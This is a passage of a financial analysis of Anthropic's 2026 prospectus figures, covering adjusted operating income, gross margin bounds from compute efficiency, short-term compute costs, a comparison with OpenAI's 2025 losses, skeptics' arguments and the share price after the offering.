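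The loss reflects a cost to the other shareholders, because the lender receives shares worth much more than it paid. But it comes from how Anthropic raised money in the past, and is almost no guide to whether selling Claude is profitable. The lenders recorded gains. Amazon, which had bought $8 billion of Anthropic's notes, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice. Once they formally become shares, these charges should stop.

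### What the adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that it excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. According to 吕, it also excludes legal settlements. On this measure, Anthropic lost about $0.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, then made about $2.2 billion in the second and $2.5 billion in the third. Its adjusted margin rose from −13% to 19%, then fell to 15%.

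Anthropic's adjusted result for the third quarter was $3.1 billion better than its ordinary one because it excluded about $1.1 billion of pay in shares and $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Excluding the share pay makes the result look better than it should. Anthropic would have to pay staff more cash if it stopped giving them shares, and new shares reduce existing shareholders' stakes. Excluding the donations is easier to justify if the charge was unusual than if the company keeps matching them every year.

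Excluding only the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 8.5%, compared with 8.4% in the second quarter. Compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue between the two quarters, but other costs, excluding the donation charge, fell from 43% to 33%. The second quarter may also have included some donation costs, in which case its margin without them would be slightly higher.

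Anthropic's cash flow looks more favorable. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, including about $2.7 billion in the loss-making third quarter. Mowshowitz cited the first half's cash flow when he wrote that Anthropic "is profitable". That goes too far, since cash flow also leaves out pay in shares. But that pay was at most about $3.4 billion over the nine months, so even if Anthropic had paid it in cash, its operations would still have brought in more than $3 billion.

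### Whether gross margins are positive

Amodei told Patel that gross margins were "very positive". Anthropic's compute efficiency counts training as well as inference, so it is not a gross margin, but it sets a lower limit on the margin. If *r* is compute efficiency and *s* is the share of compute that serves customers, the gross margin is 1 − *s*/*r*. The margin would be lowest, at 1 − 1/*r*, if all compute served customers.

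| Quarter of 2026 | All compute serves customers | Half does | One-third does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 64% | 76% |
| Second | 52% | 76% | 84% |
| Third | 42% | 71% | 81% |

The margin was therefore positive throughout the first nine months of 2026, regardless of how Anthropic divided its compute. The margin for the last quarter of 2025 is less certain because revenue was below the compute bill. If 40% of compute served customers, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the margin was about 41%. Amodei's phrase "very positive", used in February, was accurate for the first quarter of 2026 but generous for the last quarter of 2025.

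Downing found that less than a third of first-half compute served customers, which supports the last column. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* also supports it, if the 85% in the headline is the gross margin for the first half. Inference would then have cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the cost of all compute.

PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter before the filing appeared. That is lower than the 52% Anthropic would have had if it had done no research, so the estimate was too low unless it included costs other than compute, most likely the cloud companies' share of sales. If the cloud companies kept 20% of sales, counting their share as a cost of serving customers would reduce the margin by about ten percentage points. An 85% margin would become about 75%, still above the 67% in Amodei's compute example.

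### Whether the models earn back their research

The accounts also allow a rough test of Amodei's claim that each model makes money. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, including pay. If between a third and a half of its compute served customers in the third quarter, its gross profit for that quarter was $12 billion to $13.7 billion. More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than about six months old, so those models earned roughly $10 billion of that gross profit. This is about as much as Anthropic spent on all research and development in the first half of the year.

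If sales and administration took about 26% of revenue, as in the first half, the new models would need four to five months to cover the research. That is still much faster than GPT-5, which earned back about 40% of its cost in four months. The timing is imprecise because Anthropic did some of the work on these models in 2025, and some of its research in early 2026 was for later models. Amodei's example counts only gross profit. By that measure, Anthropic's models covered the research in about three months, while the $1 billion model in his example covered its training in four.

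The company still lost money that quarter because its spending had grown again. It spent an average of $4.5 billion a quarter on compute in the first half and more than twice that in the third quarter. This is the pattern Amodei described, in which a company loses money even though its models are profitable.

### Profit in 2026

Amodei said in February that Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million. MarketWatch noted that this was its only profit in seven quarters.

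Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*, a newsletter written before the accounts appeared, gave two reasons to doubt this profit. The first, that the $559 million forecast at the time left out pay in shares, no longer applies because the final figure includes such pay and was still higher. The second was that SpaceX had charged Anthropic a reduced rate for compute in May and June. Two months at the full rate would have cost $2.5 billion, so an average reduction of more than 39% would account for the whole profit. But Anthropic was still moving onto SpaceX's machines in those months, so it may have paid less because it had fewer chips to use rather than because it got a discount.

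To make an operating profit for 2026, Anthropic needs an operating profit of more than $1.26 billion in the last quarter. If sales stay at October's run rate of $81 billion, revenue for the quarter will be about $20 billion, and an operating margin of just over 6% would be enough. Anthropic's margin in the second quarter was higher than that. Anthropic nevertheless warned investors in its prospectus that "our losses will continue", the kind of warning companies often include to protect themselves from lawsuits.

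Amodei's own examples subtract only compute from revenue. By that measure, Anthropic has already made $14.4 billion in 2026.

### Comparing Anthropic with the $100 billion example

The lab in Amodei's compute example has $150 billion of revenue and spends $100 billion on compute, a compute efficiency of 1.5. Anthropic's compute efficiency was higher than that in both the second and third quarters of 2026, and was 1.77 over the first nine months of the year. But the lab in the example keeps a third of its revenue as profit, while Anthropic kept 8% in the second quarter and nothing in the third.

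In the second quarter, Anthropic had $6 billion left after paying for compute. It spent $5 billion of that on other costs, which Amodei's example leaves out. At an efficiency of 1.5, the same compute would have brought in $8.3 billion of revenue, and Anthropic would have lost $2.3 billion after those other costs.

If a lab spends a fraction *o* of its revenue on other costs, it needs an efficiency of 1/(1 − *o*) to break even.

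| Quarter of 2026 | Other costs as a share of revenue | Efficiency needed | Actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 2.75 | 1.40 |
| Second | 43% | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| Third | 45% | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| Third, without the donation charge | 33% | 1.50 | 1.72 |

If other costs keep falling as a share of revenue, Anthropic will get closer to Amodei's simple version, though the cloud companies' share limits how far these costs can fall.

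### What the third quarter says about forecasting

Amodei told Patel that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand. The first half of 2026 fits this well. According to Analytics Drift, he said at a developer conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen 80-fold growth in the first quarter. The 80-fold figure must be an annual rate, since a company that triples its run rate in a quarter is growing about 80-fold a year. Anthropic had ordered compute for a much smaller business, and efficiency rose from under 0.7 to 2.08 in two quarters.

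The third quarter is harder to explain with this rule. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

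The $5 billion is the total Anthropic spent on short-term compute, and only part of it was the extra cost of buying late. The table shows how much Anthropic would have saved by buying the same compute at long-term prices.

| Extra price of short-term compute | Saving at long-term prices | Operating result | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $0.6 billion | about zero | 1.83 |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | $1.1 billion profit | 2.07 |
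| 100% | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion profit | 2.30 |

A premium of only 13% for short-term compute over long-term compute would explain the entire loss, and "significantly more" suggests a larger difference. If the premium was 50%, efficiency at long-term prices would have been almost the same as in the second quarter. The second quarter's figure probably includes some short-term compute too, because Anthropic's other compute cost $4.9 billion in the third quarter, less than its total compute cost in the second.

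On this evidence, Anthropic lost money because it had underestimated demand a year or more earlier. When customers arrived, it could have turned some away, used only its cheap compute and probably remained profitable. Instead, it rented expensive capacity to serve them and continue its research. If so, Amodei's rule fails only because it leaves out renting at short notice.

The growth figures suggest a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic may have overestimated demand. Spending on compute rose 78% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply it almost exactly tenfold in a year, but revenue rose only 47%. Each extra dollar of compute brought in $1.25 of extra revenue, compared with $3.15 in the second quarter. If Anthropic rented chips in the summer expecting sales to keep growing as they had in the spring, Amodei's rule predicts a loss.

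Both mistakes could have happened, since the long-term orders and the summer rentals relied on forecasts made at different times. The higher price of short-term compute accounts for some of the 78%, and some of the new chips may have gone to research that Anthropic wanted regardless of sales. The quarter would have been profitable without the donation charge, which is unrelated to forecasting.

Nolan reported that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. Margins should recover as that happens if the loss came from buying compute late. But if weak demand caused the loss, margins could fall further, because the contracts for the new capacity will be harder to leave.

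### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost 4 cents per dollar in the first nine months of 2026.

In 2025, however, the two companies looked much more alike. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of that year was about $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, a loss of $1.81 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. If that equalled its total compute spending, its compute efficiency was about 0.76, compared with about 0.62 for Anthropic. Losses on that scale therefore don't rule out a profit soon afterwards, but they don't show that OpenAI will make one, because Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the following year.

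OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributed the roughly $40 billion beyond OpenAI's operating loss to the same kind of revaluation that affected Anthropic. The firm also pointed out that about half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, which owns part of the company, and that about 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor.

There are far fewer figures for 2026. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September. It would break even on that revenue only if its yearly costs had risen by no more than about 47% from 2025. That seems unlikely, because its research costs alone rose about 2.5-fold in 2025. 吕 cited market reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Parekh wrote that OpenAI's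 own share sale was expected in 2027.

### The skeptics' case

The writer Ed Zitron has argued for years that the business cannot work. In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* (2025), he argued that labs lose money running their models, that newer models make this worse by generating more tokens before they answer, and that costs would not come down. He also said the labs' customers were in trouble. Cursor, a coding tool that was then Anthropic's largest customer, reportedly sent Anthropic all of its revenue, and the search company Perplexity had spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on cloud services and models. He thought such companies could survive only by raising prices more than their users would accept.

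Zitron was right about the size of the losses in 2025. He doubted reports that Anthropic would lose only $3 billion that year, and its net loss was $7.7 billion, though part of that may come from revaluing notes. He expected OpenAI to spend at least $15 billion on compute, and it paid Microsoft alone more than that.

He was wrong that margins could not improve. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, including training compute, rose fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. By 2026 its gross margin was positive under any assumed split of its compute. It did this while cutting prices.

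His point about customers is somewhat weaker now, because Anthropic depends less on a few of them. Sacra reported that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, and that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. But outsiders can't easily tell how many of these customers make money from what they buy. If many are startups spending investors' money, some of Anthropic's revenue depends on those investors continuing to fund them.

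SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), a guest column by Jason Bloomberg, argues that AI companies may have diseconomies of scale, in which each unit of output costs more to produce as the company grows. Software companies become more profitable as they grow because another copy costs almost nothing. Cloud companies had to buy a server for every few customers, but their cost per server fell as they expanded.

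Most of Anthropic's record contradicts Bloomberg's argument. The company's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to 48 cents while revenue grew 31-fold. It then rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, which fits that argument, but Anthropic had cut its prices, so customers received more tokens for each dollar. The cost per token therefore rose by a smaller percentage than the cost per dollar of revenue, or may even have fallen.

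A buyer as large as Anthropic can still push up the price of compute when chips are scarce. This may have happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic needed more capacity than suppliers could provide at normal prices. The problem comes from Anthropic growing faster than the supply of chips, so it should ease if that growth slows or suppliers catch up. If compute remains expensive after Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives, Bloomberg's argument will look much stronger.

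### Since the share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The final price was higher, at $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). At that price, the $81.3 billion raised corresponds to about 980 million shares, also more than proposed.

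Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, argued that Anthropic was still far from supporting itself and had covered much of its compute bill by selling stakes to suppliers such as Amazon and to other investors. He expected it to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after going public, which would give it more time.

Mowshowitz had pointed out that Anthropic raised $141 billion before the sale and still held $131 billion. Since its founding, the company had used only about $10 billion of the money it raised, less than half of OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone. Phillips's description is fairer for 2025 than for 2026, when Anthropic's operations brought in cash. His concern about the future is harder to answer because Anthropic has committed to buy so much compute.

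Anthropic's share price has moved a great deal. The shares were offered at $83. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* shows that they opened at $111.50. On 1 December, MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that the investment bank Baird had begun covering the shares with a recommendation to buy. On 4 December they rose 11% to close at $91.88, so they had closed the day before just below the offer price.

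Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading, according to news headlines. That is around 150 times its annualized adjusted operating income for the third quarter. Investors who paid that price were counting on profits far larger than any in the accounts.
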